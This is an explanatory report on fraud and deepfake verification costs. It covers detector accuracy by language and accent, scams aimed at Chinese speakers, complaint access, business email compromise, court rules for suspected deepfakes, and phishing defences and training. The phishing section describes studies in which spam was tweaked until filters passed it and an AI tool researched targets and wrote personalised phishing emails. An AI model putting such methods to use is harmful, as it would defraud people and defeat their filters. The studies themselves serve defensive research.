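By this measure, the newest results look excellent. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from the detector's maker, reports an equal error rate of 0.23 per cent on about 906,000 clips in 13 languages. English and Chinese had the highest rates, at 0.44 and 0.35 per cent, while the other languages had rates of 0.10 per cent or less, except for Icelandic, which had too few genuine recordings to judge. But the fakes came from 31 open-source programs, and the test left out ten sets of clips from commercial voice services because their owners hadn't released them.

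Li and colleagues' clips, which platforms had compressed and users had often reposted, were much harder to classify. Most of the 11 detectors they tested had equal error rates between 40 and 50 per cent. The table shows results for three of them in some of the languages.

| Equal error rate | AASIST | ML_SSLFG | ALLM4ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33.7% | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| Chinese | 52.0% | 39.3% | 49.5% |
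| Spanish | 35.0% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| French | 16.4% | 80.4% | 43.0% |
| Hindi | 37.4% | 42.8% | 46.9% |
| Hebrew | 45.3% | 1.4% | 43.8% |
| Hungarian | 4.7% | 33.4% | 35.3% |
| Ukrainian | 53.9% | 58.9% | 50.1% |
| Average of all 14 languages | 35.2% | 44.1% | 44.8% |

A rate above 50 per cent means the detector tended to score real clips as more artificial than fakes. English ranked fourth, ninth and seventh out of the 14 languages, so its speakers had no consistent advantage. The extreme results for Hebrew and Hungarian may be due to chance, because Li and colleagues had few clips in some of the smaller languages.

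Language also wasn't the main reason the detectors performed poorly. ML_SSLFG had an equal error rate of about 5 per cent on an earlier collection of English YouTube clips, but 45 per cent on the new English ones. Newer fakes and the platforms' audio processing are more likely explanations.

Language affects how well some detectors work. *SpeechFake* (2025) trained two detectors on English and Chinese and tested them in 46 languages. One did markedly worse in languages it hadn't been trained on. The other, built on a speech model already trained on many languages, did well in most of them. A test in *AUDDT* (2025) suggests that what a detector learns may carry over to closely related languages but not to unrelated ones.

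However, it is hard to predict which languages detectors will handle badly. In *DeepFense* (2026), which covers 23 languages, equal error rates for Swahili were around 15 per cent with one family of speech models and about 2 per cent with two others. With different training data, German became the hardest language, at 29 to 36 per cent. *BabelFake* (2026) tested detectors on fake videos in five European languages, and no language was consistently the hardest.

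These results don't show that detectors simply work in English and fail in other languages. A small-language community may suffer more from not knowing how well a detector works. A bank in London can test one on thousands of English recordings before buying it. A bank in Reykjavik may have to rely on an average for other languages, and the Swahili results show how misleading that average could be.

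### When software mistakes an accent for AI

Someone may lose money by trusting a fake call that a detector missed, while an honest caller has to prove who she is if the detector mistakes her accented voice for a fake. An equal error rate averaged over all speakers can hide the second problem.

*FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) tested six synthetic-speech detectors on genuine English recordings by people in their twenties with five different accents. The detector that had done best on a standard benchmark wrongly flagged South Asian women about 52 percentage points more often than Canadian women, and South Asian men about 33 points more often than Australian men. At a call centre, the gap between the two groups of women would mean about 520 more false alarms per 1,000 genuine calls from South Asian women.

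The gap depended heavily on the cut-off. With two other cut-offs, the difference between South Asian and Australian men was only 6 or 7 points. A detector can also show a small gap because it does badly on every accent, and one of the six flagged every genuine clip. Volunteers made the recordings with their own equipment, so some of the gap may come from differences in microphones rather than accents.

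All six detectors were trained on a benchmark published in 2019, and newer detectors may be fairer. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* reports that its own detector flags only 0.42 per cent of genuine speech, but that overall rate could hide a serious problem for a small group. If people with a particular accent supplied 0.5 per cent of the genuine clips, the detector could flag half of their clips and still have the same overall rate.

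A strong accent may also give families a little protection against clones. *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used three cloning services to clone the voices of 40 Mandarin speakers, half of them with heavy regional accents. Sixty-seven listeners compared the clones with the originals. They rated the accented speakers' clones as less like the real person than the standard speakers' clones. They also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, especially for accented speakers. The cloning services had apparently weakened the accents.

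A mother might notice if her son suddenly sounded like a newsreader. The study can't show how often this would happen, because its listeners heard the real voice alongside the clone and had never met the speakers. It also excluded listeners from the speakers' dialect regions, who might have noticed more.

Speakers of other languages don't seem much better or worse than English speakers at detecting fake voices in general. Bhatti and colleagues cite an experiment by Mai and colleagues as showing that people detect fake speech poorly across languages. They also cite research suggesting that a caller's accent and ethnicity affect whether people fall for phone scams. A familiar accent could therefore make a scammer more persuasive, even to a listener who knows that voices can be faked.

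### A call from the insurer, then from the police

The FBI's November 2025 notice *Criminals Impersonate US Health Insurance Providers and Chinese Law Enforcement* describes a scam aimed at Chinese speakers in the United States. The victim gets a call in Chinese that appears to come from a real health insurer's claims department. The caller asks about recent surgery claims, shows fake invoices over video software and demands payment.

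If the victim denies having had surgery, the caller transfers them to someone posing as a Chinese police officer, who asks for personal details, threatens extradition or prosecution in China, and demands a large payment as bail. The criminals may also make the victim install video software and stay connected for 24-hour surveillance, which would make it hard to call a friend or the real insurer without being noticed.

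The notice doesn't mention AI, and the scam works without it because the victim has never met the clerk or the officer, so there is no familiar voice to clone. AI could still make the scam cheaper to run in other languages if software can replace a fluent caller.

Fear of the authorities makes this scam more effective. Chinese students may have family in China or plan to return there, so a threat from the Chinese police could worry them more than one from an unknown American official. An episode of the podcast *Inside the FBI* describes criminals who threatened such students with arrest or even violence if they didn't pay. Victims who are unsure of their visa status may also be afraid to call the American police, although the FBI's warnings don't include an estimate of how often this happens.

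Foreign police must coordinate with US federal authorities before doing any legitimate work in the country, according to FBI advice that UC Riverside (2024) passed on to its students and staff. Knowing this would help many of these victims, but new arrivals may be unaware of it. The FBI also recommends checking claims on the insurer's website or through its customer service line, which may mean finding an interpreter first.

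The scam also hurts honest callers. Patients may hang up on the Mandarin speakers a clinic hires to help them, because the FBI has warned of scam calls in Chinese about medical bills.

### Can victims report fraud in their own language?

The FBI notice doesn't give the number of victims or their losses, so it can't show that Chinese speakers lose more than others. Complaint figures would be a poor guide even if officials sorted them by language, because people who can't complain in their own language are probably less likely to complain. Suppose English speakers and Vietnamese speakers each lose $100 million, but English speakers report 6.7 per cent of their losses and Vietnamese speakers 2 per cent. The official figures would be $6.7 million and $2 million, and the Vietnamese speakers would wrongly appear safer.

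The FTC has acknowledged a gap of this kind. It had long taken reports in English and Spanish, but Monica Vaca, a deputy director at the agency, said in Crossings TV's *FTC Scales Language Barriers to Battle Scammers* that getting them in other languages "has been a limitation for us". By November 2023, people could file complaints in other languages too (National Consumers League, 2023). The FTC listed Mandarin, Tagalog, Vietnamese and Arabic among those available by phone. Any rise in complaints from speakers of these languages after 2023 could come partly from the new service.

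The phone service was open only from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m. Pacific time, according to American Community Media's *FTC Scales Language Barriers to Battle Scammers*, so a Californian with an ordinary day job would have had to call before work or during a break. California has a particular need for the service because nearly seven million of its residents speak English less than "very well," according to the California Attorney General's *Limited English Proficient Consumers*, which uses 2015 census figures. The American Community Media report also says that the FTC's complaint websites offered forms in dozens of languages, although the agency's own announcement mentioned only English and Spanish for online reports.

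People need warnings before they have anything to report. The FTC says in its language access plan that its work with ethnic and community media has led to hundreds of articles in multiple languages on consumer protection and how to report problems. Someone who doesn't read English-language news might see one of these articles but never see an FBI notice.

Federal policy has since moved the other way. In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language and revoked an order from 2000 that had required agencies to help people with limited English. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Designating English as the Official Language of The United States* (2025) notes that the new order didn't require agencies to cut any services. That July, however, the Justice Department said in *Justice Department Releases Guidance on Implementing President Trump’s Executive Order* that it would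 lead an effort to "minimize non-essential multilingual services".

New guidance in November 2026 went further. Velázquez reports that it asks agencies to work only in English, including on forms and websites and in public announcements and outreach, unless the law requires translation or they need it to do their jobs. An agency would now have to justify warning consumers in other languages, though it could reasonably argue that it can't protect them without warnings they understand.

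The Justice Department has also encouraged agencies to use AI for the translations they keep. In Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025), a former federal official said that AI translation tends to be less accurate for legal and policy documents, and worried that people could miss out on benefits by misunderstanding a form. Bad translation could also make a genuine notice look fake. If a benefits office sends out unchecked Spanish translations and scammers write fluently, a reader who still judges letters by their grammar will trust the scammers' letter over the real one.

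People with limited English plausibly lose more to fraud than other people, but this evidence doesn't show it. There is a stronger case that they have a harder time checking for fraud and reporting it, and some of that burden could move to the companies that want their business. California already requires a business that negotiates mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean to supply the contract in that language. A similar rule for fraud warnings would require a bank that opens accounts in Vietnamese to explain in Vietnamese how to tell whether a call from the bank is real.

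## Do small institutions pay more to check what is real?

A large bank can spread a translator's fee for a Vietnamese fraud warning over thousands of customers. A credit union with forty Vietnamese-speaking members pays about the same fee. Many checks on what is real work this way, because part of the bill stays the same however many people an organisation employs:

cost per employee = (fixed costs + cost per check × number of checks) ÷ number of employees

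Fixed costs include writing rules for approving payments and buying the minimum subscription to detection software. A second approver can also be a fixed cost. A large finance department already has one, but a ten-person charity with a single bookkeeper may need its director to approve every large payment, and suppliers wait when the director is away. Small email senders have had similar trouble meeting spam rules.

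A forensic expert costs far more. In *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey moves forensic testimony answers to the top* (Robinson, 2026), 20 of 47 respondents put the hourly rate for forensic expert testimony above $550, the most common answer. If one disputed recording took an expert ten hours at $550 an hour, the bill would be $5,500, although time spent examining a file may cost less than time spent testifying.

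Call-backs, in which an employee rings a supplier to confirm new bank details, provide a comparison. The assumptions are that each call takes ten minutes, staff time is worth $23.47 an hour (the rate Social Security uses for its callers), and the organisation makes two calls a year for each employee.

| Employees | Expert for one recording | Expert cost per employee | Call-backs for a year | Call-back cost per employee |
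|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5,500 | $550 | $78 | $7.80 |
| 500 | $5,500 | $11 | $3,900 | $7.80 |
| 10,000 | $5,500 | $0.55 | $78,000 | $7.80 |

Per employee, the expert costs the smallest organisation a thousand times as much as the largest, while call-backs cost both the same. A call-back costs about $3.90, which adds 0.8 per cent to a $500 invoice and almost nothing to a $50,000 one. But an organisation that calls only when bank details are new or have changed will make few calls.

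The table also overstates the average burden of experts on small organisations. If disputed recordings turn up in proportion to staff, an organisation with 10,000 employees will have 1,000 times as many as one with ten, and the average cost per employee will be the same. But the large organisation can budget a predictable sum, while the small one may pay nothing for decades and then get a $5,500 bill. Insurance or a shared expert could fix much of that problem, but neither would give a charity a second person to approve its payments.

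### An invoice with new bank details

Most organisations that have to check a payment are guarding against business email compromise, in which a criminal breaks into or imitates a supplier's email account and sends an invoice with new bank details. If nobody checks the change, the organisation pays the criminal and may not find out until the real supplier asks for its money.

Americans reported losing $3.05 billion this way in 2025, or about $123,000 per complaint, according to the FBI. Only investment fraud caused larger reported losses. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only about $30 million, or 1 per cent, of the total, so the known contribution of cloned voices is small so far, and the fraud works well without them.

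SecureWorld describes criminals following up a fraudulent email with a call in the cloned voice of a chief executive. Its warning that calling back a "known" number is no longer reliable goes too far, because an employee who rings a supplier on a number from the organisation's own records will normally reach the supplier. A cloned voice is dangerous when the criminal places the call or provides the number to ring.

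One company that responded to a January 2026 survey by the US Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) avoided a loss to fraud only by luck. Its staff received an email with new bank details from someone posing as a client. They called the number in the email to confirm the details, and the check failed to catch the fraud. Their payment system then failed to save the change, so the money went to the right account. When the criminal complained, staff sent a second payment, but the bank returned it because the criminal's account couldn't accept wire transfers.

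The FBI doesn't break down these losses by size of organisation, and some victims aren't organisations. In March 2025 an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received instructions, apparently from the title company, to wire over $1.3 million to a criminal's account. The FBI got the account frozen. A month later, a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank questioned the transfer because of the earlier freeze, and the city's bank recalled it.

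In 2021, before voice cloning was widespread, criminals diverted $2.3 million from the town of Peterborough, New Hampshire, by posing as the local school district and a building contractor. The town has about 6,400 residents, so this came to roughly $360 per resident.

### Who gets the money back?

AFP's survey is the best evidence on how losses vary with an institution's size. Truist, a bank that sells fraud protection, funded it, but AFP designed the questions and wrote the report. The 465 respondents worked mostly in corporate treasury departments, which manage an organisation's cash.

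| In 2025 | Revenue under $1 billion | Revenue of $1 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced attempted or actual payments fraud | 67% | 81% |
| Lost money, of those that experienced fraud | 48% | 66% |
| Recovered none of the money | 24% | 19% |
| Recovered some, but less than 10% | 24% | 12% |
| Reported a deepfake attempt, of those that experienced fraud | 5% | 8% |

AFP concludes that when fraud succeeds, smaller organisations are "far more likely to absorb the full financial loss", but its figures support a weaker claim. Of the smaller organisations, 24 per cent recovered nothing, compared with 19 per cent of the larger ones, a gap that could easily be chance in groups this small. The difference is more convincing if we also count organisations that recovered less than a tenth of the loss, which raises the shares to 48 and 31 per cent.

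The larger organisations were also more likely to lose money. Multiplying the first two rows shows that 53 per cent of them did, compared with 32 per cent of the smaller ones. If the recovery figures describe organisations that lost money, about 15 per cent of the smaller group and 17 per cent of the larger group lost money and recovered little or none of it, so size made hardly any difference by that measure.

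But the survey counts any organisation with revenue below $1 billion as "smaller". Only 7 per cent of respondents, or about 33 organisations, had revenue under $50 million, and a ten-person charity is unlikely to have a treasury department. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the organisations that would find a loss hardest to survive.

The size of the loss relative to the organisation matters more than these percentages. Arup lost $25.6 million in the Hong Kong video-call fraud, about $1,400 for each of its roughly 18,000 employees, and said its financial stability was unaffected. The average business email compromise loss of $123,000 would cost a ten-person firm $12,300 per employee, and the firm might not be able to pay its staff that month.

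Fast reporting improves the chance of recovery. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 cases of several kinds of fraud, averaging almost $300,000 each, and froze 58 per cent of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal. A company whose treasury staff check its accounts daily can report a fraudulent transfer the same day, while a charity with a part-time bookkeeper may not discover it until the end of the month. This could explain some of the difference in AFP's recovery figures, though the survey didn't test it.

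Broader surveys of security capacity have similar trouble reaching small organisations. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) describes "a widening technological divide". In the previous year's edition, 35 per cent of small organisations considered their cyber resilience inadequate, seven times the share in 2022. The share of large organisations that said so nearly halved over the same period. Small organisations' security is unlikely to have worsened that much in three years, so the survey may have reached different organisations, or small ones may have become more worried.

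The Forum developed the 2026 report with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells security services. Few small organisations have a chief information security officer, but 316 of the 804 leaders who answered held that title, according to BusinessGhana's *Cyber Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats*.

Large companies' worries about their suppliers can also create work for small firms. Rowe reports in *WEF on changing global cyber risk landscape* that 65 per cent of large companies in the Forum's survey named suppliers and other outside parties as their greatest barrier to cyber resilience, up from 54 per cent a year earlier. A large company can respond by making its suppliers fill in security questionnaires or prove their bank details again. A plumber with twelve corporate customers may then have to answer twelve sets of questions after changing banks, and wait for payment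 until each customer is satisfied.

### The same duties for a small bank

Small banks have less freedom to decide how much checking is worthwhile. Nacha, which writes the rules for the main US network for payroll and other bank-to-bank payments, introduced new fraud-monitoring duties in 2026. According to AFP's summary, every bank that sends these payments had to monitor them for fraud from 20 March, whatever its size. Large banks also had to start monitoring the payments they receive on that date, while smaller banks had until 22 June.

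If a monitoring system cost $100,000 a year, a bank with 5 million accounts would pay two cents per account, and a bank with 5,000 accounts would pay $20. These invented figures probably overstate the gap, because a small bank can buy monitoring from a company that serves hundreds of others. Nacha also requires monitoring that is "risk-based", which should let a bank with few risky payments run a simpler system. That bank would still need someone to investigate the alerts, and each false alarm delays a customer's payment.

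In Britain, small payment firms must also reimburse many scam victims, including very small businesses and charities, so the rule that protects these organisations can be expensive for the firms.

### Can't they just walk down the corridor?

Small organisations can easily check a suspicious request in person, while most large ones can't. In an organisation of ten people, a bookkeeper who gets a strange call from the director can walk over and ask about it, so even a perfect voice clone fails if the director is in the office. Arup's employee in Hong Kong couldn't do that with a colleague on another continent.

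AFP's figures fit this argument, since smaller organisations reported fewer deepfake attempts and fraudulent phone calls. But criminals may prefer larger targets, or larger organisations may be better at noticing attempts.

Knowing your colleagues helps less when the criminal poses as someone outside the organisation. AFP says fraudsters mainly impersonate suppliers or executives, and a bookkeeper may never have met the supplier. A small charity's volunteer treasurer who works from home and sees the director once a month may not know the director well either.

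The cheap alternative is to ring the supplier on a number already on file. AFP's respondents rated it highest of eight measures. Of the organisations surveyed, 94 per cent used it, and 63 per cent rated it "very effective". The ratings are respondents' opinions of their own controls, so they don't measure how much fraud the calls prevented. But the calls need no software, and only 17 per cent of organisations used AI to fight payments fraud. A small organisation that always makes the call could get much of the protection a large one has.

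### When the school has to judge a recording

An organisation can't check a recording by calling back, as it can with a request from a supplier. In January 2024 a clip spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He received threats, and left the school while officials investigated. In April police announced that forensic analysts had found the recording to be fake, and arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. In 2025, without admitting guilt, Darien accepted a conviction for disturbing the school's operations.

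Even if everyone at the school knew Eiswert's voice, that didn't settle whether the recording was real. Neither did asking him, because a guilty principal would also have denied it. The case even suggests that small workplaces are at a disadvantage, since a colleague is more likely than a stranger to have a grudge and can easily record someone's voice.

Pikesville belongs to one of the larger school districts in the United States, and it still had to wait three months for police and outside analysts to establish whether the recording was real. A small private school would have had to choose between hiring an expert and deciding by itself whether to suspend someone. Suspending someone over a fake recording could be a serious mistake, and so could failing to act on a real one.

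A local newspaper that receives such a clip has even less time. At the price in the earlier example, a full examination would cost about a month of an American reporter's pay, for a story the paper might not be able to publish. An editor can look for someone who was in the room, which takes only ordinary reporting. But if no one comes forward, the paper must either hold back a story that could be true or risk publishing a fake. Sharing specialists makes more sense than expecting every newsroom to hire its own. WITNESS, a human rights group, already connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic analysts.

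### Who pays to prove a recording in court?

A party offering a recording in US federal court needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and a witness who knows about the recording can usually provide that. In a forthcoming paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), three legal scholars argue that the rules depend on people being able to tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. The listening experiments give good reason to doubt that people can.

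A committee of judges and lawyers has drafted a stricter rule for suspected deepfakes. Its chair, Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the working draft of Rule 901(c), which has two steps:

1. The party that calls a recording fake must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it with generative AI.
2. If it does, the party offering the recording must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine.

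The first step protects people with little money from the liar's dividend. Suppose a café worker sues for $6,000 in unpaid overtime, and her main evidence is a recording of the manager. If the café merely says the recording could be a deepfake, she doesn't have to hire anyone. According to the committee's note, a broad claim isn't enough to put her to the "time and expense" of answering it. Canadian courts have taken a similar approach without a new rule. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) cites an Ontario case in which the court rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.

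The second step could be expensive. According to the committee's note, a witness with knowledge of the recording will not ordinarily be enough, because that person may have been fooled. The worker might need an expert, whose $5,500 fee would take nearly all the money she could win. A café trying to prove its own recording is genuine would have the same problem.

How often this happens will depend on how easily a challenger can pass the first step. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the rule, lists facts that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested could support a challenge. They include missing metadata (the details a device stores about when and how it made a file), a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. An honest worker could easily have all of these problems if she sent the recording to a friend through a messaging app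 and later lost her phone.

Brinsa argues that courts will increasingly rely on records of a file's history, which often belong to a company. That seems likely under this list. An employer with an automatic archive could produce the original file and a log of everyone who opened it, while a worker might have only a copy on a friend's phone.

She may not be able to replace the expert with cheap detection software either. Another draft rule, Rule 707, would apply when a party presents AI output at trial without an expert, and would ordinarily require the party to bring one to explain how the system reliably produced the output. If she showed a deepfake detector's score to a jury, it would probably fall under this rule. The judge could still consider the score when deciding whether to admit the recording, because the ordinary evidence rules mostly don't bind judges on that question.

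For now, few people face these costs. Brinsa reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026 had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. The survey did not cover state courts, which hear most family and small-business disputes, and it could not count fakes that nobody questioned. In one Texas case, an informant's fabricated audiovisual material helped get a person indicted. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Nobody has established that the informant used AI.

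The small number of challenges is a reasonable argument for waiting, and the committee has adopted neither draft. In May 2026 it decided to keep Rule 901(c) ready in case courts need it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that Rule 707 is more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that by November officials were moving towards shelving the project, partly over concerns about burdens on litigants.

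Neither draft says who would pay the experts. In American civil cases each side normally hires its own, so the richer side can afford a better one. Courts can pay for experts for criminal defendants who can't afford them, but the café worker has no such right.

Rule 706 already lets a judge appoint the court's own expert, and in most civil cases the judge decides how the parties split the fee. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) scheduled a presentation on the rule that year, though not specifically about deepfakes. One neutral expert would cost less than two opposing ones, and a judge could make the employer pay most of the bill if it had raised the challenge and could better afford it.

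## What did earlier waves of phishing and phone fraud show about relying on careful users?

Email users have had to check what is real for more than twenty years, though courts have barely begun to decide who should pay for such checking. In the early 2000s criminals began sending large numbers of emails that seemed to come from PayPal, eBay or a bank. Each linked to a copy of the company's login page, and anyone who typed a password there gave it to the criminals. Companies responded mainly by telling customers how to spot the fakes.

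*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) describes how advice on spotting phishing kept going out of date. Early phishing emails were full of spelling mistakes and often led to numeric web addresses, so experts told people to watch for both. Criminals then registered names such as "paypa1", with the number one in place of the last letter. When experts told people to check the spelling, criminals put the correct name at the start of a longer address they controlled. By 2009 the US government's computer emergency team was offering 51 tips, each at least a page long. Even someone who had learned them all could recognise only some bad addresses and could never be sure that an address was safe.

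### Defences that didn't need a careful reader

Email providers meanwhile built filters to remove suspicious messages before anyone saw them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) found that many email programs blocked the ordinary spam they had planned to use in an experiment, so they made it gradually less suspicious until every program they tested let it through. The filters stopped the crudest messages without any effort from recipients, but a criminal could get past them by the same trial and error.

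Browsers began warning people about known phishing pages around 2006. In a 2013 study of about 25 million browser warnings, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that people ignored 9 per cent of phishing warnings in Firefox and 18 per cent in Chrome, but 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about certificates, the files that confirm a website's identity. Cormac Herley had argued in 2009 that practically all certificate warnings were false alarms, so people seem to take a warning seriously if it is usually right.

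The evidence is clearest for stronger login. Google reported in 2019 that codes sent by text message stopped 96 per cent of bulk phishing attacks on accounts and 76 per cent of targeted ones, while physical security keys stopped all of them. A key checks the site's address and won't respond to a copy of the site, so it works even if the copy has fooled the key's owner. But the owner may have to buy the key, and can lose access to the account if the key is lost.

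Email providers also began checking where messages came from. The owner of a domain (the part of an email address after the @) can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and a key for checking the digital signature on each message. These checks make it harder for a criminal to use a bank's exact domain, but messages can still pass them if the criminal registers a similar-looking domain and sets it up correctly.

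Some of this protection made it harder for genuine senders to get their mail delivered. In 2014 Yahoo told other providers to reject messages from Yahoo addresses that failed the checks. Discussion lists often alter messages slightly, which breaks the signature, so providers rejected genuine messages too. Filters also have little history by which to judge a small firm that runs its own mail server. They may put its invoices in the junk folder, and the firm may find out only when customers don't pay.

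In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their messages, make it easy to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent. Google applies these rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. A charity that sends one newsletter to 6,000 supporters on Gmail would be covered, and 18 complaints would put it at the limit. The authentication standards are free, but a charity without technical staff may have to hire someone to set them up correctly. Still, one person can do this once for the whole charity, whereas relying on careful readers would require all 6,000 supporters to inspect every message.

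It is hard to say how much each defence reduced losses, because companies introduced them at overlapping times and criminals changed their methods. Some criminals began persuading people to send money themselves, which a security key can't prevent. According to the FBI, Americans reported losing $216 million to phishing in 2025 and about 14 times as much to business email compromise, although some of those frauds also began with a phishing email.

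People aged 60 and over filed 2,856 phishing complaints with IC3 in 2023 and 48,064 in 2025, a 17-fold increase. Over the same period, complaints from people of all ages fell from roughly 300,000, the figure Heiding and colleagues give for 2023, to 191,561. It is hard to believe that older people's share of complaints rose from 1 per cent to 25 per cent in two years. Complainants don't have to give their age, so much of the jump may come from changes in how many gave it, or in how the FBI sorted complaints. The losses are more worrying, since the total for all ages rose from $19 million to $216 million, although changes in sorting could have affected that too.

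### Does training make people more careful?

Employers often require phishing training, partly because regulators and insurers expect it. The usual method is to send staff a fake phishing email and show a lesson to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of this method with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Each employee received one simulated email a month for eight months in 2023, and the campaigns used ten different emails.

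The trial had five groups of about 3,950 people each. Members of the control group who clicked a link saw an ordinary error page. One training group saw a page of general tips, and another worked through interactive questions about an example email. The other two groups got versions of these lessons based on the email they had just clicked.

| Simulated email | Clicked in the control group | Clicked in the training groups (average) |
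|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login problem | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

The trained groups' average click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's, before rounding. In an organisation of 1,000 people, that would mean about 120 clicks on a typical email instead of 138, and a criminal may need only one. The wording of the email affected the click rate far more than the training did. By the eighth month, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

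Every employee, including those in the control group, had to take a general security course once a year, so the 1.7 points measure only what the extra lessons added. The annual course doesn't seem to have helped much either, since people who had just finished it clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

More than half of the sessions with the extra lessons ended within ten seconds, and staff finished only 24 per cent of them. They completed the general interactive lesson 16 per cent of the time and the tailored one 24 per cent of the time. Staff who finished an interactive lesson were about 19 per cent less likely to click later than those who were offered one but didn't finish it.

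Employees who finished the lessons clicked on phishing links less often, but this doesn't show that making everybody finish would help. The trial assigned the lessons at random, while employees chose whether to finish them. Someone patient enough to answer every question may also read email more carefully, and might have clicked less often without any lesson.

Ho and colleagues recognise that careful people may be more likely to finish lessons, but think the lesson itself probably helped. If carefulness were the explanation, they argue, those who finished the static pages should have done better too, and they didn't. This argument is weaker than it looks, because employees only had to press a button at the bottom of a static page to finish it, so finishing one is weaker evidence of carefulness. The groups with interactive lessons also clicked almost exactly as often overall as the groups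 with static pages, but so few people finished that those averages could hide a real benefit. To find it, researchers would have to get a random selection of employees to finish.

Other large trials have been no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees in which Lain and colleagues found that trained staff clicked phishing links more often than untrained staff. In a smaller follow-up, training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning staff of consequences if they failed again. Earlier laboratory studies had found larger benefits, perhaps because volunteers paid attention; in one, they spent 15 minutes on the training.

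### Emails written for one person

AI has made the reader's task harder. In an experiment by Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, 30 to 44 per cent of recipients clicked links in emails written by GPT, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people wrote using expert rules. The gap had closed by the following year. Heiding and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for information about each target, wrote a personal email and sent it. They tested it on 101 people recruited around universities, whom they divided at random into four groups:

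| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, a single click changes the result by four percentage points. The true rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 35 to 71 per cent, so the tie with the experts is partly luck. The experts also wrote one email about a research project for their whole group and didn't investigate each person. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them readier to click. Among the older volunteers in California, whose emails were less personal, only 11 per cent clicked.

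The low cost of the AI emails matters more than their tie with the expert's emails. Software can research thousands of strangers, which an expert can't do by hand, and its research was accurate and useful for 88 per cent of the participants. But nearly a third of UC San Diego Health's staff clicked an email about holiday policy that needed no personal research, so a criminal targeting a large employer may gain little from tailoring emails to each person.

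AI can also help filter these emails. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, caught 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 genuine ones. With so few genuine emails in the test, the model's real false alarm rate could have been as high as 15 per cent.

### Practising with a pretend scammer

Short lessons at work may fail because people are busy, so a more absorbing lesson might do better. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, tried one with 144 people aged 50 and over at a community centre in China. Everyone first read the same material about fraud. One group then chatted with an AI model playing a scammer, another tried to persuade an AI "victim" not to pay, and a third read a scam conversation. The control group read only the fraud material.

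Participants then read new scam conversations and picked out the scammer's tactics from a list. Those who had talked to the scammer or helped the victim did better than the control group, and the helpers did better than the people who had only read a conversation. The helpers may have done better because they had more practice. Their chats covered all three intended tactics 90 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those who talked to the scammer, many of whom lost interest and stopped.

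When 84 participants returned a month later, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. The trained groups hadn't got noticeably worse, so the training may still have had an effect that the smaller sample may have hidden. A bigger weakness is that every conversation in the tests was a scam. Someone who had become suspicious of everyone could have scored well, and the trial didn't test how participants would treat a genuine message from a bank or a grandson.

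### When ignoring advice makes sense

Security experts often blame careless users for ignoring advice. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that ignoring it can be rational, because everyone has to follow the advice all the time while only a few people would otherwise become victims. By his reasoning, advice is worthwhile only if:

cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

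Suppose a fraud catches 1 per cent of people a year and each victim spends ten hours sorting it out. That averages about six minutes per person a year. A precaution that takes each person more than one second a day would waste more time than the fraud does, even if it stopped every case.

Herley applied this to phishing in the United States, where he put losses at $60 million a year. If 180 million online adults each spent a minute a day checking web addresses, their time, valued at twice the minimum wage, would be worth $15.9 billion a year, or about 265 times the losses. Banks also reimbursed most victims, so customers who checked addresses were mainly saving their banks money. The point about reimbursement applies less well to distress scams, because victims who send the money themselves often bear the loss.

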